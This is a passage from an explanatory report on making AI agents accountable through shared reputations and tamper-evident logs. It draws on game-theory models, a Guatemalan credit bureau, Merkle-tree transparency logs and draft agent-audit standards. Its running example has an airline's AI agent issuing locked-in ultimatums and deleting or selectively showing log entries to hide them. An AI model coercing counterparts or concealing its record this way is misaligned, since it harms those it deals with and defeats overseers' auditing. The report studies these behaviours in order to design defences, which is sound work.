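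A player who can erase new entries from its record can always keep the record it has today, so its prospects never get worse. Others therefore can't punish it and can only reward it, by treating it better as good entries build up. Because each act of cooperation requires a sacrifice, it has to improve the player's prospects further, and there is a limit to how good they can get. After a limited number of good acts, the player has nothing left to gain and stops cooperating, so over a long life it cooperates only a small fraction of the time.

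Pei's proof puts a ceiling on how often a player cooperates. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 each time, payoffs range from −1 to 2, and a player values the next round at 90% of the current one. A player who expects to have 100 dealings cooperates in at most about 25% of them. The ceiling falls to 2.7% for 1,000 dealings and 0.27% for 10,000. An agent that deals many times a day would probably discount each round by less than 10%, which would raise the ceilings, because they depend on how long the agent will operate compared with how far ahead it looks.

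Players with medium-length lives can sustain some cooperation, under certain conditions on the payoffs. Newcomers cooperate until they have one good entry, then rely on it while defecting against everyone. If lives are too long, the population fills up with these veterans, and a good entry is no longer worth earning.

The result also holds if players can't erase entries but can choose which ones to show. A2A works much like this today, since the company that runs a server decides which past tasks outsiders can see. A new counterpart would therefore learn very little from favourable logs chosen by a long-running agent.

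### Would numbered entries help?

Pei notes that the result doesn't cover records that reveal exact dates or the number of undisclosed entries, because a player can't keep such a record unchanged by erasing entries. Numbering every dealing might therefore help, though this is an inference from the model that Pei didn't prove. If the airline's agent can show entries 1 to 50 except for 17 and 32, the next airport knows that two are missing. If airports treat a missing entry as harshly as a proven ultimatum, the agent gains nothing by erasing one, and its prospects can get worse when it misbehaves. That would remove the obstacle in Pei's model, but it wouldn't guarantee good conduct, because counterparts still have to act on what they see.

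The agent must not control the numbering, or it would number only the dealings that went well. Each dealing also needs its number before either side knows how it will end. Ali and Miller (2016) discuss a similar arrangement, where partners sign and time-stamp a document before they deal and send it to a public repository. Everyone then knows that the dealing took place and takes silence about it as a sign of guilt, so the partners reveal whatever they can prove. But if they can prove only that they met, the arrangement fails, because the offender and the victim would both rather claim that all went well. An entry with only a number and the word "completed" would hide the airline's ultimatum, so it would also need evidence of what the parties said, such as signed messages.

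An agent can also have gaps through no fault of its own, because a system crashed or a spiteful counterpart refused to file its part of an entry. If airports excused two gaps in every 100, an agent with 1,000 dealings could hide 20 ultimatums, but if they excused none, any counterpart could harm an agent by withholding an entry. Letting either party file evidence alone would probably help. Numbering also doesn't reveal dealings that the parties never register.

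Another option is to let entries expire. Pei suggests a platform could show only the ratings from the past six months, so a player would have to keep earning good ratings to maintain a good record. Showing the latest 50 entries, however old, would not have this effect, because a player with 50 good ones could stop adding entries and still have a good record.

### A new credit bureau in Guatemala

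Credit bureaus offer evidence of what happens when separate reputations are combined. In 2001 Guatemala's three main microfinance lenders, which make small loans to people with little or no collateral, agreed to share their records. Until then, applicants were supposed to tell each lender about their other debts and past defaults. *The Supply- and Demand-Side Impacts of Credit Market Information* (de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet, 2009) follows one of the lenders, Genesis, as it starts to use the new bureau.

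The lenders wanted to see each other's data but worried that rivals would poach their best clients, so only lenders that contributed data could consult the bureau, and its reports didn't identify the lender behind each loan. The bureau later grew to cover 14 institutions. Like the law merchant's rule, the contribution requirement made members do something that helped everyone in order to get something each wanted for itself. Lending also suits honest reporting because a lender has little opportunity to cheat once it has handed over the money.

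Genesis connected its 39 branches to the bureau in stages between August 2001 and January 2003, so the researchers could compare branches that had it with those that didn't yet. The order wasn't random, but they found no sign that it depended on how well loans were doing. Genesis didn't tell its borrowers about the bureau, and a 2003 survey found that almost none of them knew of it. From June to November 2004, the researchers ran a randomised training programme that explained it to 5,000 borrowers. This let them separate the effect of the lender seeing more from the effect of borrowers knowing that it could.

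Genesis dropped clients at a 15% higher rate when it first used the bureau. Loans to new clients more than made up for the lost business, and clients chosen with the bureau's help repaid better. Existing clients who passed the check got larger loans and repaid slightly less well. An earlier study of the system, *Credit Information Systems in Less Developed Countries* (Luoto, McIntosh and Wydick, 2007), found that loan arrears fell by about 2 percentage points after branches began to use it.

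Teaching borrowers about the bureau had a smaller effect on their behaviour. Repayment improved modestly and only for a while. The training also made borrowers 10% more likely to take a loan from another lender, and some coped with the extra debt much better than others. J-PAL's *Providing Credit Information to Borrowers to Improve Repayment in Guatemala*, a summary from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, warns that weaker borrowers lost access to credit, women more often than men. This was partly because borrowing groups pushed out some of their worse-performing members after the training.

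So the bureau seems to have worked more by helping the lender choose clients than by making borrowers behave better. But the study probably understates the effect on borrowers' behavior. By the time of the training, Genesis had already used the bureau to drop many of the borrowers with the most room to improve. The training also covered only people who borrowed in groups, and the bureau reported each group's repayments as a whole, so one member's lapse was hard to trace. A registry that listed only the platform AI agents ran on would also make it hard to tell which agent was responsible.

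## Whether visible records restrain threats or make them credible

Genesis could use the credit bureau's records to turn risky borrowers away. A small airport that depends on one airline has no such choice. If it reads that the airline's agent has carried out its threats before, it may simply give in sooner, and then the shared record has helped the aggressor. The argument for this has four steps:

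1. Later counterparts learn from the record what the agent threatened and what it did when someone resisted.
2. They can't tell whether its next threat is a bluff, so they judge by the record.
3. A counterpart that expects the agent to carry out the threat does better by giving in.
4. These later concessions are worth more to the agent than it loses by carrying out a threat now and then.

### A reputation for toughness

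*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) models this mechanism with a chain store that wants to keep rivals out of its markets. The chain faces one possible rival after another, each in a different town, and every rival sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a rival stays out, it earns nothing and the chain earns more than 1. If the rival enters and the chain shares the market, the rival earns *b*, which is between 0 and 1, and the chain earns 0. If the chain starts a price war instead, it loses 1 and the rival gets *b* − 1, which is also a loss.

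If everyone knows these payoffs, the chain's threat of a price war isn't credible. The chain won't fight the last rival, because there are no later rivals to deter. Fighting the second-to-last rival can't change what the last one does, so the chain won't fight there either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, back to the first.

Kreps and Wilson then add a small probability, *q*, that the chain enjoys price wars. Now even an ordinary chain has a reason to fight early on, because sharing a market once would prove that it is ordinary, and every later rival would enter. Rivals foresee this, so with *n* towns left and no entry so far, a rival stays out if *q* is greater than *b*ⁿ. If *b* is 1/2 and *q* is one in a thousand, this holds whenever at least ten towns are left, since (1/2)¹⁰ is 1/1,024. A chain with 40 towns ahead of it would keep out the first 31 rivals without a fight.

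Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach a similar result when rivals suspect that the chain may follow a fixed rule of always fighting. Suppose each rival could earn at least three-quarters as much elsewhere as it would by entering unopposed. A chain that always fights will then face at most four entries if rivals initially put the chance of such a rule at about one in a thousand, and at most nine if they put it at one in a million, however many towns there are. The reputation is worth more when the chain can use it more often and with shorter waits between uses, so it would be especially useful to an AI agent that negotiates all day. The historical evidence is less clear. Milgrom and Roberts mention shipping lines that used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, but accept that it is hard to tell whether the lines meant to scare off others.

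For the airline's agent, the locked instruction takes the place of a taste for price wars. Other airports only need to suspect that the lock is real, and they might well do so. *The Commitment Races problem* points out that an AI system can bind itself by changing its own code. A shared record would let the agent prove its toughness once, instead of separately to each airport over private channels.

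The same record would hurt an agent that bluffs. In Kreps and Wilson's model, the chain store permanently loses its reputation if it backs down once. Over private channels, an agent can back down at one airport and still seem unwilling to yield at the next.

The chain-store models also leave out the business that a party making threats can lose when others refuse to deal with it. A rival that stays out gives the chain what it wants, whereas an airport that refuses to deal with the airline takes business away from it. The third step of the argument is therefore the weakest, because an airport with other airlines to choose from may prefer refusing to giving in.

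### How many readers have to refuse

The example of the 40 counterparts can include both responses. The harsh demand still gains the agent 10, and the other 39 counterparts all read about it. Each reader that yields adds 1 to the agent's gain, through softer terms later on, and each that refuses to deal takes away 1. If *r* of them refuse, the agent ends up with

10 + (39 − *r*) − *r* = 49 − 2*r*.

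At least 25 of the 39 readers, or 64%, have to refuse before aggression leaves the agent worse off. With 24 refusals it is still 1 ahead, and with 25 it is 1 behind. In the original example ten refusals were enough, because counterparts that hadn't read the record didn't benefit the agent, whereas here each reader that yields offsets one that refuses.

If all 39 yield, the record raises the gain from 10 to 49. Adding readers raises the gain if fewer than half of them refuse and lowers it if more than half do. With 399 readers, the threshold is 205 refusals, just over half. A yielding reader may also give up more than one unit, since the original victim gave up 10. If each yielding reader gave up 10 as well, 37 of the 39 would have to refuse.

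A reader that refuses a threat loses its own deal, while most of the benefit goes to others. Kreps and Wilson note that an opponent who plays only once has little reason to fight. An opponent that will play again has a reputation to protect. When a chain store faces the same rival repeatedly and neither is sure how tough the other is, each holds out in the hope that the other will give in first, and ordinary players on both sides lose money in the meantime. A record that also showed how counterparts respond to threats would therefore give regular traders more reason to refuse, but it would also lead to some costly standoffs.

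Research on today's language models is mixed on whether they would yield to threats. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that models work out what the other side wants but don't reliably use it to bargain well, and that their final agreements depend heavily on the opening offers. A harsh opening demand might do well against such agents, although the experiment tested bargaining over several issues, not threats. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that models tend to reject low offers in this game, as people do, unless prompted to act as purely rational maximisers. A company that tells its agent simply to get the most out of every deal may therefore be making it more likely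 to yield.

### Accepting an unfair demand five times in six

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has an answer to the commitment race that doesn't require knowing the aggressor's past. Suppose two agents can share $10 if they agree on a split. One thinks $5 each is fair, but the other has locked itself into demanding $6. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the first agent accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The aggressor can then expect slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so it would have done better to ask for $5. By the same rule, the first agent would accept a demand for $8 with a probability slightly below 5/8.

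Under this policy, the responder gets $4 about five times in six, or $3.33 on average, whereas always refusing would leave it with nothing. That is useful when the other side honestly believes that $6 is fair. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, gives the general principle that an agent should accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under a fair one.

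If all 40 counterparts followed this policy, the agent would gain nothing from harsh demands, even if news of them never spread. A record of carried-out threats wouldn't help it either, because the counterparts would respond to the size of the demand and not to how frightening the agent is.

This can deter an aggressor only if it knows the policy before it locks in its demand, so showing how the counterpart responds matters more than showing the aggressor's history. Past responses reveal the policy slowly. An agent that follows it will accept ten $6 demands in a row about 16% of the time, and could then pass for one that always gives in. The chance of an unbroken run of acceptances doesn't fall below 5% until the 17th demand. A principal could reveal the policy faster by publishing it and letting an auditor check that its agent follows it.

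The counterpart also needs to know roughly what the demand is worth to the aggressor. If the airport underestimates how much the airline would save from halved fees, it will accept the demand too often.

A deterrent also has to account for the aggressor's other opportunities. Yudkowsky warns that a less favourable deal is no deterrent if the other side can get the same offer again elsewhere. Suppose a buyer needs only one deal and can take its $6 demand to a second seller if the first refuses. If each seller accepts with probability 5/6, the buyer succeeds 35 times in 36 and can expect about $5.83, compared with $5 if there were only one seller. To hold the buyer to $5 without knowing about each other, the sellers would each have to accept less than about 59% of the time. With a shared record, the second seller could see that the first had refused and also refuse, which would restore the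 original deterrent. But the second seller would then have to turn down a profitable deal, which is the problem the medieval merchants had with embargoes.

Even a well-known policy won't stop an agent that committed to its demand before learning of the policy. In about one in six such cases, the deal collapses or the agent carries out its threat.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tests a way to make such failures less harmful. The principal trains or sets up its agent to give the same weight to a threatener burning $100 as to the threatener spending $100 to hurt the principal. The threatener can then threaten to burn money instead, and if the agent refuses, the principal is not harmed. Across 101 scenarios, fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a three-step procedure were both much better than a plain instruction at making models treat the two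 kinds of threat alike. In the procedure, the model identifies a money-burning threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and responds to that in a fresh context.

These results suggest that developers can build a chosen response to threats into an agent. However, the threatener still has to believe that the agent works this way, and a surrogate goal doesn't make threats less profitable. A surrogate goal would therefore work best alongside a policy of refusing some threats.

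### Records that leave out the provocation

A record of harsh acts may not show whether they were deserved. Suppose a record shows that an airline withdrew its flights from half of the airports it dealt with. The record would be the same whether the airline left only the airports that broke their agreements or chose airports at random. Other airports would have a good reason to keep their agreements in the first case, but doing so wouldn't protect them in the second.

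Luo and Wolitzky (2025), in *Marginal Reputation*, analyse this problem with a game in which a long-lived agent meets a series of opponents, each of whom either cooperates or attacks. The agent gets a private and slightly unreliable signal of which it was, then either accommodates the opponent or fights. Later opponents see whether the agent fought, but not what signal it had received. The agent's payoffs are:

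| | No attack detected | Attack detected |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodate | 1 | *y* |
| Fight | *x* | 0 |

Both *x* and *y* lie between 0 and 1, so fighting always leaves the agent worse off in the short run. It would still like a reputation for fighting only when it detects an attack, since that would deter attacks, whereas fighting at random deters nobody. Observers can learn from the record how often the agent fights, but they can't learn directly when it does.

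Luo and Wolitzky prove that this limit disappears when *x* + *y* is less than 1. Fighting reduces the agent's payoff by *y* after a detected attack and by 1 − *x* otherwise, so the condition means that the agent loses less by fighting after an attack. However often it fights, a self-interested agent will choose the occasions when it loses least. Observers can work this out, so they can infer when the agent fights from how often it fights. A patient agent can then do at least as well as if it had publicly committed to fight only after attacks.

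If *x* + *y* is greater than 1, the agent gives up less by fighting opponents who cooperated than by fighting those who attacked. Observers expect it to fight cooperators at least as often as attackers, so they have no reason to cooperate. When signals are 90% accurate and *y* is 0.6, a patient agent can secure a payoff of about 0.9 per round if *x* is below 0.4. If *x* is above 0.4, and opponents start out nearly sure that the agent is self-interested, it gets only about 0.64.

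Withdrawing flights probably meets the condition, because leaving an airport that keeps its word sacrifices more than leaving one that doesn't, so a bare count of withdrawals might be enough. Ultimatums seem different, because they probably work best against counterparts that are reasonable and easily frightened. A log that only counted ultimatums could lead readers to conclude that being reasonable invites more of them.

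The positive result also depends on what observers already suspect about the agent. Suppose they think it may be one of two committed kinds, one that fights only after detecting an attack and another that fights just as often but at random. Consider an example where an opponent that cooperates earns 1 if the agent accommodates it and loses 0.5 if the agent fights, while an opponent that attacks earns 1.5 if accommodated and nothing if fought. With signals that are 90% accurate, the opponent cooperates only if it believes there is at least about a 42% chance that the agent is the first kind. Where agents that fight at random are common, one that fights only after detecting an attack may therefore struggle to prove this from a list of its fights.

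Recording the circumstances as well would solve this. If later opponents can see past signals along with past actions, a patient agent can earn a reputation for fighting only after attacks, whatever *x* and *y* are. For the airline, each entry would need to include the demand, what the airport had done beforehand, how the airport answered and whether the airline carried out its threat. However, visible prices could help competitors collude.

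Records that include context can also help unfair agents. Luo and Wolitzky quote the economist Thomas Schelling's point that a threat persuades people only if they also believe that giving in will spare them. An airline with a detailed record of leaving every airport that refused its demands, and staying at every one that paid, would have shown that it carries out its threats and spares those who give in. Its next ultimatum would be more persuasive than one from an airline with no record, unless the airports that read the record were known to refuse so often that the airline would be worse off for making the demand.

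## How tamper-evident interaction logs work

Those who later deal with an agent can judge it by its record only if they can trust the entries. For example, an airport could invent an ultimatum, or an airline could delete a real one. Cryptography makes it hard to forge or alter a record unnoticed, but it can't ensure that people record an interaction in the first place or that what they record is true.

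### Signatures from one side and from both

A digital signature uses a matching pair of keys, a private key that the airline keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. When the airline's agent signs a message, anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. If the agent signs its ultimatum, the first airport can show the message to a second one, and the airline can't plausibly deny signing it unless someone stole the private key.

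A signature's value as evidence depends on who signs. If the airport writes and signs its own note about the ultimatum, the signature proves only that the airport vouches for the note. An airport using A2A is in roughly this position because A2A messages have no standard signature field.

A record with both signatures is better evidence, since neither side can later describe a different deal. But an airline that has just made a threat won't want to sign a description of it. The two agents can avoid this by signing each message as they send it and including in each reply a fingerprint of the message it answers. If the airport's agent ignores unsigned messages, the airline has to sign its threat for it to have any effect. The sender of the final message still can't prove that it arrived.

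### Hash chains

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string that a program computes from data of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry in a log contains the hash of the entry before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed logging format for AI agents, gives the rule as

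prev_hash(*N*) = SHA-256(record(*N* − 1)).

The software first puts each record into a standard form, so that any two programs hash the same bytes for the same record. Suppose a log has 100 entries and the airline alters entry 40. The hash of entry 40 no longer matches the hash stored in entry 41. The airline can correct entry 41, but that changes its hash too, so the airline has to redo every entry up to the last. Anyone who kept a copy of the original hash of entry 100 will notice that it has changed.

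If nobody outside the airline kept a copy, the airline can rewrite the whole chain. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) built a log of this kind for agents that work across organisations. Their check caught forged signatures and any change to an entry's agent, model, time, tool or hashed arguments. It didn't catch deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. An airline could therefore delete an ultimatum and everything after it. They also note that anyone with the organisation's signing key could build an alternative history that passes every check.

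A chain is also awkward to share. To prove that entry 40 belongs to the chain that ends at entry 100, the airline has to hand over entries 41 to 100 so that the reader can recompute the hashes, and those entries may concern other airports.

### An eight-entry Merkle tree

A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, lets a log's keeper prove one entry without showing the rest. For a log with eight entries, the keeper builds the tree in four steps:

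1. Hash each entry, which gives H1 to H8.
2. Hash these in pairs. H1 and H2 give H12, and the other pairs give H34, H56 and H78.
3. Hash the results in pairs, which gives H1234 and H5678.
4. Hash those two together to get a single hash, the root.

The root depends on every entry, so changing any entry changes it. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the keeper sends the reader the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes H4, H12 and H5678. The reader hashes entry 3 to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, combines that with H12 to get H1234, and combines that with H5678. If the result matches the published root, entry 3 is in the log.

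Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of about a million (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a Merkle-tree log for agents that run on a person's own computer. With 10,000 entries, its proofs took up 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, and it could record about 400 actions a second. Adding an entry to Nguyen and Husain's hash chain took about 24 millionths of a second, while a language model often needs seconds to write a reply. Logging is therefore unlikely to slow negotiations enough to matter.

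A reader also needs to know that the keeper hasn't rewritten old entries since the last visit. Suppose an airport saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of H1234 and H56 together. When the log has grown to eight entries, the keeper sends a consistency proof, which consists of H1234, H56 and H78. The airport combines the first two and should get the old root. It then combines H56 with H78, combines H1234 with the result, and should get the new root. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged.

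A transparency log is an append-only list that works this way. Its keeper regularly signs a statement of the current root, the log's size and the time, called a signed tree head. Someone who submits an entry gets a receipt, a signed proof that the entry is in the log. An airport that keeps its receipt can later show that the keeper accepted its entry, even if the entry has since disappeared.

### Catching a log that shows two histories

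A dishonest keeper could run two trees, showing the first airport one that contains the ultimatum and the second airport one that doesn't. The proofs each airport received would still verify, because each tree is consistent with itself.

The airports can catch this by comparing signed tree heads. If two heads have the same size but different roots, the keeper's own signatures prove that it cheated. If the sizes differ, the airports can ask for a consistency proof between the two heads, which the keeper can't produce. But airports that don't know about each other won't compare heads.

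Outside witnesses can check a log's consistency on behalf of its readers. A witness stores the last tree head it saw, requests a consistency proof for each new one, and signs the new head only if the proof is valid. Readers then reject any head without enough witness signatures. Monitors also check the log regularly and report inconsistencies.

The more signatures readers require, the more dishonest witnesses a keeper needs to get two conflicting heads accepted. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures. The two heads need six signatures in total, so the keeper needs only one dishonest witness to sign both, and can show each of the four honest witnesses just one head. If readers require four signatures, the two heads need eight, and the keeper needs three dishonest witnesses. Requiring all five would be safer still, but one offline witness would then hold up the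 log.

### How browsers made logging compulsory

Certificate Transparency shows that this can work on a large scale. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that a certain key belongs to that site. Browsers trust many authorities, and traditionally any of them could issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 intruders broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued themselves false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran.

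Google engineers responded with a system of public Merkle-tree logs and published a specification in 2013. Certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue, and site owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested. In September 2015 Google found one for google.com that a Symantec-owned authority had issued without Google's permission. Zhang notes that the logs now cover billions of certificates.

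The logs cover so many certificates because browsers require logging before they trust a certificate. Chrome began in 2015 with a special class of certificates and extended the rule to all newly issued ones in 2018. Apple followed later that year, and Firefox in 2025. Chrome looks for signed receipts from at least two logs and shows the visitor a warning if they are missing. Websites can't accept such warnings, so certificate authorities routinely log the certificates they issue. A receipt is usually a promise to add the certificate soon, and browsers mostly rely on that promise and leave others to check the log's tree.

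Companies could apply a similar rule to agents. An airport's gateway could discard any message without a log receipt before the airport's agent reads it, so an unlogged ultimatum would have no effect. However, an airline could take its ultimatum to an airport that doesn't require receipts. Certificate authorities don't have that option, because a handful of browser makers reach nearly everyone on the web.

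Certificates are also easier to judge than negotiations because they are already public, and a site's owner can usually tell at once whether one is false. Negotiations are private, and often only the two sides can tell whether a log entry describes them fairly.

### An audit trail across several agents

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has received several proposals for agent logs. They are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless renewed or replaced. The IETF treats them as work in progress, and none of the drafts described below is a standard.

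*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes the most general design. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents was at fault.

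In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, the user, the agent and any outside service each record their own behaviour. Up to three auditing services support them: an audit store that keeps the records, an attestation service that vouches for how they were produced, and a transparency log that makes any later changes detectable. An auditor then compares the records with what the user wanted and allowed. One organisation can fill several of these roles, but they warn that an agent that keeps its own records can't give outsiders proof that it would be unable to deny later.

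They propose four types of record:

- **Interaction records** hold prompts, replies, approvals and refusals, along with conversations between agents.
- **Action records** hold what an agent did, such as buying the ticket, at the point where it took effect.
- **Delegation records** hold who gave authority to whom and within what limits, for example "economy class only".
- **Authorization transition records** hold changes in what an agent may do, such as the user approving a higher price.

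An ultimatum would fit in an interaction record, and the withdrawal of flights would fit in an action record. Together, the two records could hold most of what a later counterpart needs to know about a threat: the demand, the reply and what happened afterwards.

A shared audit context links the records. It combines the identifiers used in distributed tracing with the identities of the acting agent and whoever it acts for. An auditor who collects the three companies' records of the flight booking can then see who did what and in what order. No central service has to match the records, as long as everyone uses the same identifiers.

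This context follows one job from agent to agent. It doesn't by itself connect the airline's talks with one airport to its talks with another, because those are separate jobs with separate identifiers. To find both, someone would have to search for the airline or its agent by name. Kühlewind and Birkholz list a search interface for authorised auditors as possible future work. They also limit their design to proving afterwards what happened, and leave checks during a live interaction out of scope. A second airport that wanted to look up the airline before negotiating would need more than this design provides.

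The version of 7 September 2026 also lets each agent run its own audit store and send its records to its counterpart's store over the connection they already use. The airport would then have the airline's account of the talks as well as its own. This arrangement may suit rivals better, but it requires more trust in the companies, since each runs both the agent and the store.

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked the IETF in May for a session on the subject, a usual step towards forming a working group. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. Work on the draft has continued, but a common format will probably take some time.

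### Attestation and transparency

Attestation concerns whether a record is authentic. Its weakest form is the agent's own signature. Stronger forms also show what software produced the record and how that software was configured at the time. In one of these, protected hardware measures the software and signs the result, and a verifier compares this with the values it expects. Transparency is separate and concerns whether the record existed at the time someone claims it did.

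A record can be attested without being logged, or the reverse. The airline could delete a perfectly attested record of its ultimatum. It could also register a false account from tampered software, and the log would preserve that account unchanged.

Attestation could also change the bargaining. In the landing-fee example, the airport can't see whether the airline's instruction is locked. ATI's released software lets an organisation compare the hash of a caller's system prompt (the standing instructions its developer gave it) with the hash of an approved version. The airline could show the airport the text of its locked instruction and invite it to check the hash. That would make a bluff harder and a real threat more persuasive. The airport could use the same method to prove that its agent will refuse unfair demands, which would help to deter them.

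In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, such checks stopped every attempt to swap an agent's model, all of which succeeded without them. They also stopped every attempt to tamper with a system prompt, compared with 27% without them. But the released software relies on reports from the computer that runs the calling agent. If the airline controls that computer, it can fake the report. Hardware that signs its own measurements would make this harder, but ATI doesn't yet include it. Even a genuine report describes the agent only at the time of the check, and the airline might change the instruction afterward.

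### What three proposed logs record

Three more specific designs differ in what they record and who keeps the log. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) is an Internet-Draft that specifies AGTP-LOG, part of the proposed Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP). The Agent Audit Trail is also an Internet-Draft, and ATI is a research system from November 2026.

| Design | What it records | Who runs the log |
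|---|---|---|
| Hood's AGTP-LOG | The creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation and revocation of an agent's identity | The platform that issued the identity |
| Sharif's Agent Audit Trail | Tool calls, decisions, delegations, errors and similar events, with hashes in place of most content | The agent itself, or a separate component such as a gateway |
| Nguyen and Husain's ATI | Each permitted read or write of data, with the agent, model, time, tool and a hash of the arguments | The organisation where the action took place |

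None of them would let a second airport read the airline's ultimatum.

AGTP-LOG doesn't record agents' dealings with one another. It is still useful for reputation because it gives each agent a permanent identifier and a public history of suspensions that the agent can't edit. But only the platform can add entries, so an airport can't file a complaint. The platform could also refuse valid entries, backdate them or show different histories to different readers. Hood expects witnesses and monitors to limit this, but leaves the rules for both to a later version. A companion draft, *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026), extends the tamper-evident trail to every action an AGTP agent takes.

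AGTP-LOG also has a circular requirement that needs fixing. An agent's identifier is the hash of its founding document, and the log entry for that document must contain the identifier. But the document must include the receipt for that entry before anyone computes the identifier, so the platform can't meet both requirements. The latest version of AGTP-LOG, from May 2026, expired on 27 November.

The Agent Audit Trail comes closer to recording conduct. Its current version, from August 2026, lets implementers write a record before an action as well as after it, and requires the earlier record in some cases, such as when a policy blocks a decision. The earlier record proves that a check came first, which a later one can't do. But the format has no event type for an offer or a threat. An agent that sent its ultimatum through a tool would log a tool call, a hash of the message and an outcome such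 as "success". A friendly offer would have the same logged outcome, just as A2A would mark both "completed".

A larger weakness is that it divides the log into sessions. Within a session, the chain allows no missing records, and a closing record should state how many there are. But each session starts a new chain with a random identifier, so nothing links one session to the next. If the airline's agent used a separate session for each airport, the airline could delete the session containing the ultimatum and the others would still pass every check. Sharif recommends storing a hash of each finished session in a separate append-only system, which would help if every session's hash were stored there.

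ATI records what agents do with data and tools, not what they say to each other. If the airline's agent threatens the airport's agent, nothing enters the log until the airport's agent makes a permitted tool call, such as changing the fee in a database. In the simulation, all eight organisations wrote to one shared log only because everything ran in a single program. Nguyen and Husain expect each organisation to keep its own log in real use, which would leave the evidence as scattered as it is today.

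### What a valid proof leaves open

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in a log, but not that the entry is true or that the log is complete. If an airport registers a made-up ultimatum, the receipt will be as valid as one for a real ultimatum. If the airline never registers a real one, every proof about the other entries will still be valid. Completeness is the harder problem, since an agent that can leave out its worst dealings has little reason to behave well.

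Suppose an agent negotiates with 40 counterparts, gives five of them ultimatums, and leaves those five negotiations out of its own log. A reader sees 35 clean entries and no sign that any are missing. There are three partial remedies for this problem.

If a registry assigned entry numbers in advance, a reader would see five gaps but not what happened in them. Numbering entries within a single log, as Zhang's system does, is easy, but to expose a missing negotiation, an agent must use one sequence of numbers across all of its counterparts.

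Records from both sides can fill some of the gaps. If three of the five victims file their own records, the reader sees three ultimatums, and numbering also reveals two unexplained gaps. Victims can't invent messages from the airline, because they can't forge its signature. Linking each message to the one before it also makes selective quotation harder. An airport that submits the ultimatum but leaves out its own broken promise would have to explain why the earlier messages are missing. But victims may prefer to stay silent, and both sides may agree on a false story.

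**Independent recorders** don't depend on either side's willingness to report. A gateway or message broker that copies every message could capture all five ultimatums if the negotiations pass through it. Sharif argues that a separate recorder has no incentive to leave things out, but that depends on who owns it. A gateway that the airline runs is separate from the airline's agent but serves the same company. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does without a third party. Agents sign their own chained records with a key that their operating software protects, so an agent can't later deny what it signed. This is easier to set up, but outsiders still have to trust whoever controls the machine.

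Zhang's system has a similar weakness. It records every action that requires permission, and the agent can't edit the log, but someone with full control of the computer can stop the recorder and rebuild the tree. Zhang suggests adding secure hardware and outside copies of the root in the future. These would make the log harder to rewrite, but they wouldn't capture events outside the system, such as a phone call between two executives.

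Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with collusion among everyone involved. Suppose the first airport gives in to an ultimatum and agrees to describe the result as a friendly compromise. Both signatures are genuine, the entry has its proper number, and the witnesses have approved the tree. Only an outsider who had kept the messages could show that there was an ultimatum.

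## Turning logged dealings into a reputation that follows the agent

A reputation that follows an agent everywhere needs a lasting identity, ratings tied to real dealings and a common scale. Suppose a log that nobody can alter contains a genuine entry about the airline's ultimatum. The second airport can use the entry only if it can tell that it is about to deal with the same agent. It also needs to know that the complaint came from someone who really dealt with the airline, because anyone can write a bad review. If the airport reads a score instead of the messages, it has to know what the score measures, since 70 might be a poor mark from one airport and a good one from another.

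### Why cheap new names make newcomers pay

An agent can escape a bad record by taking a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled how this affects a community where everyone can see the full history of every name. In each period, players pair off at random for a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Some players leave after each period, and newcomers replace them.

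If nobody can change names, a mild rule keeps everyone honest: cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous period. A cheat gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next period. If players can change names freely, the cheat comes back as a newcomer and everyone cooperates with it again. The community could threaten to stop all cooperation after any defection, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

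What works is to make newcomers pay their dues. A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who sometimes defects and keeps the gain. If a share *α* of players leaves each period, the population is large and mistakes are rare, established players have to do this with probability

*q* = 1/[(1 − *α*)(2 − *α*)].

This makes the loss from starting again equal to the gain from cheating. A player that cheats and changes names gains 1. It stays for the next period with probability 1 − *α*, and if it does, being a newcomer leaves it worse off by *q*(2 − *α*) on average. If a tenth of players leave each period, *q* is about 58%, and a newcomer loses slightly on average in its first period.

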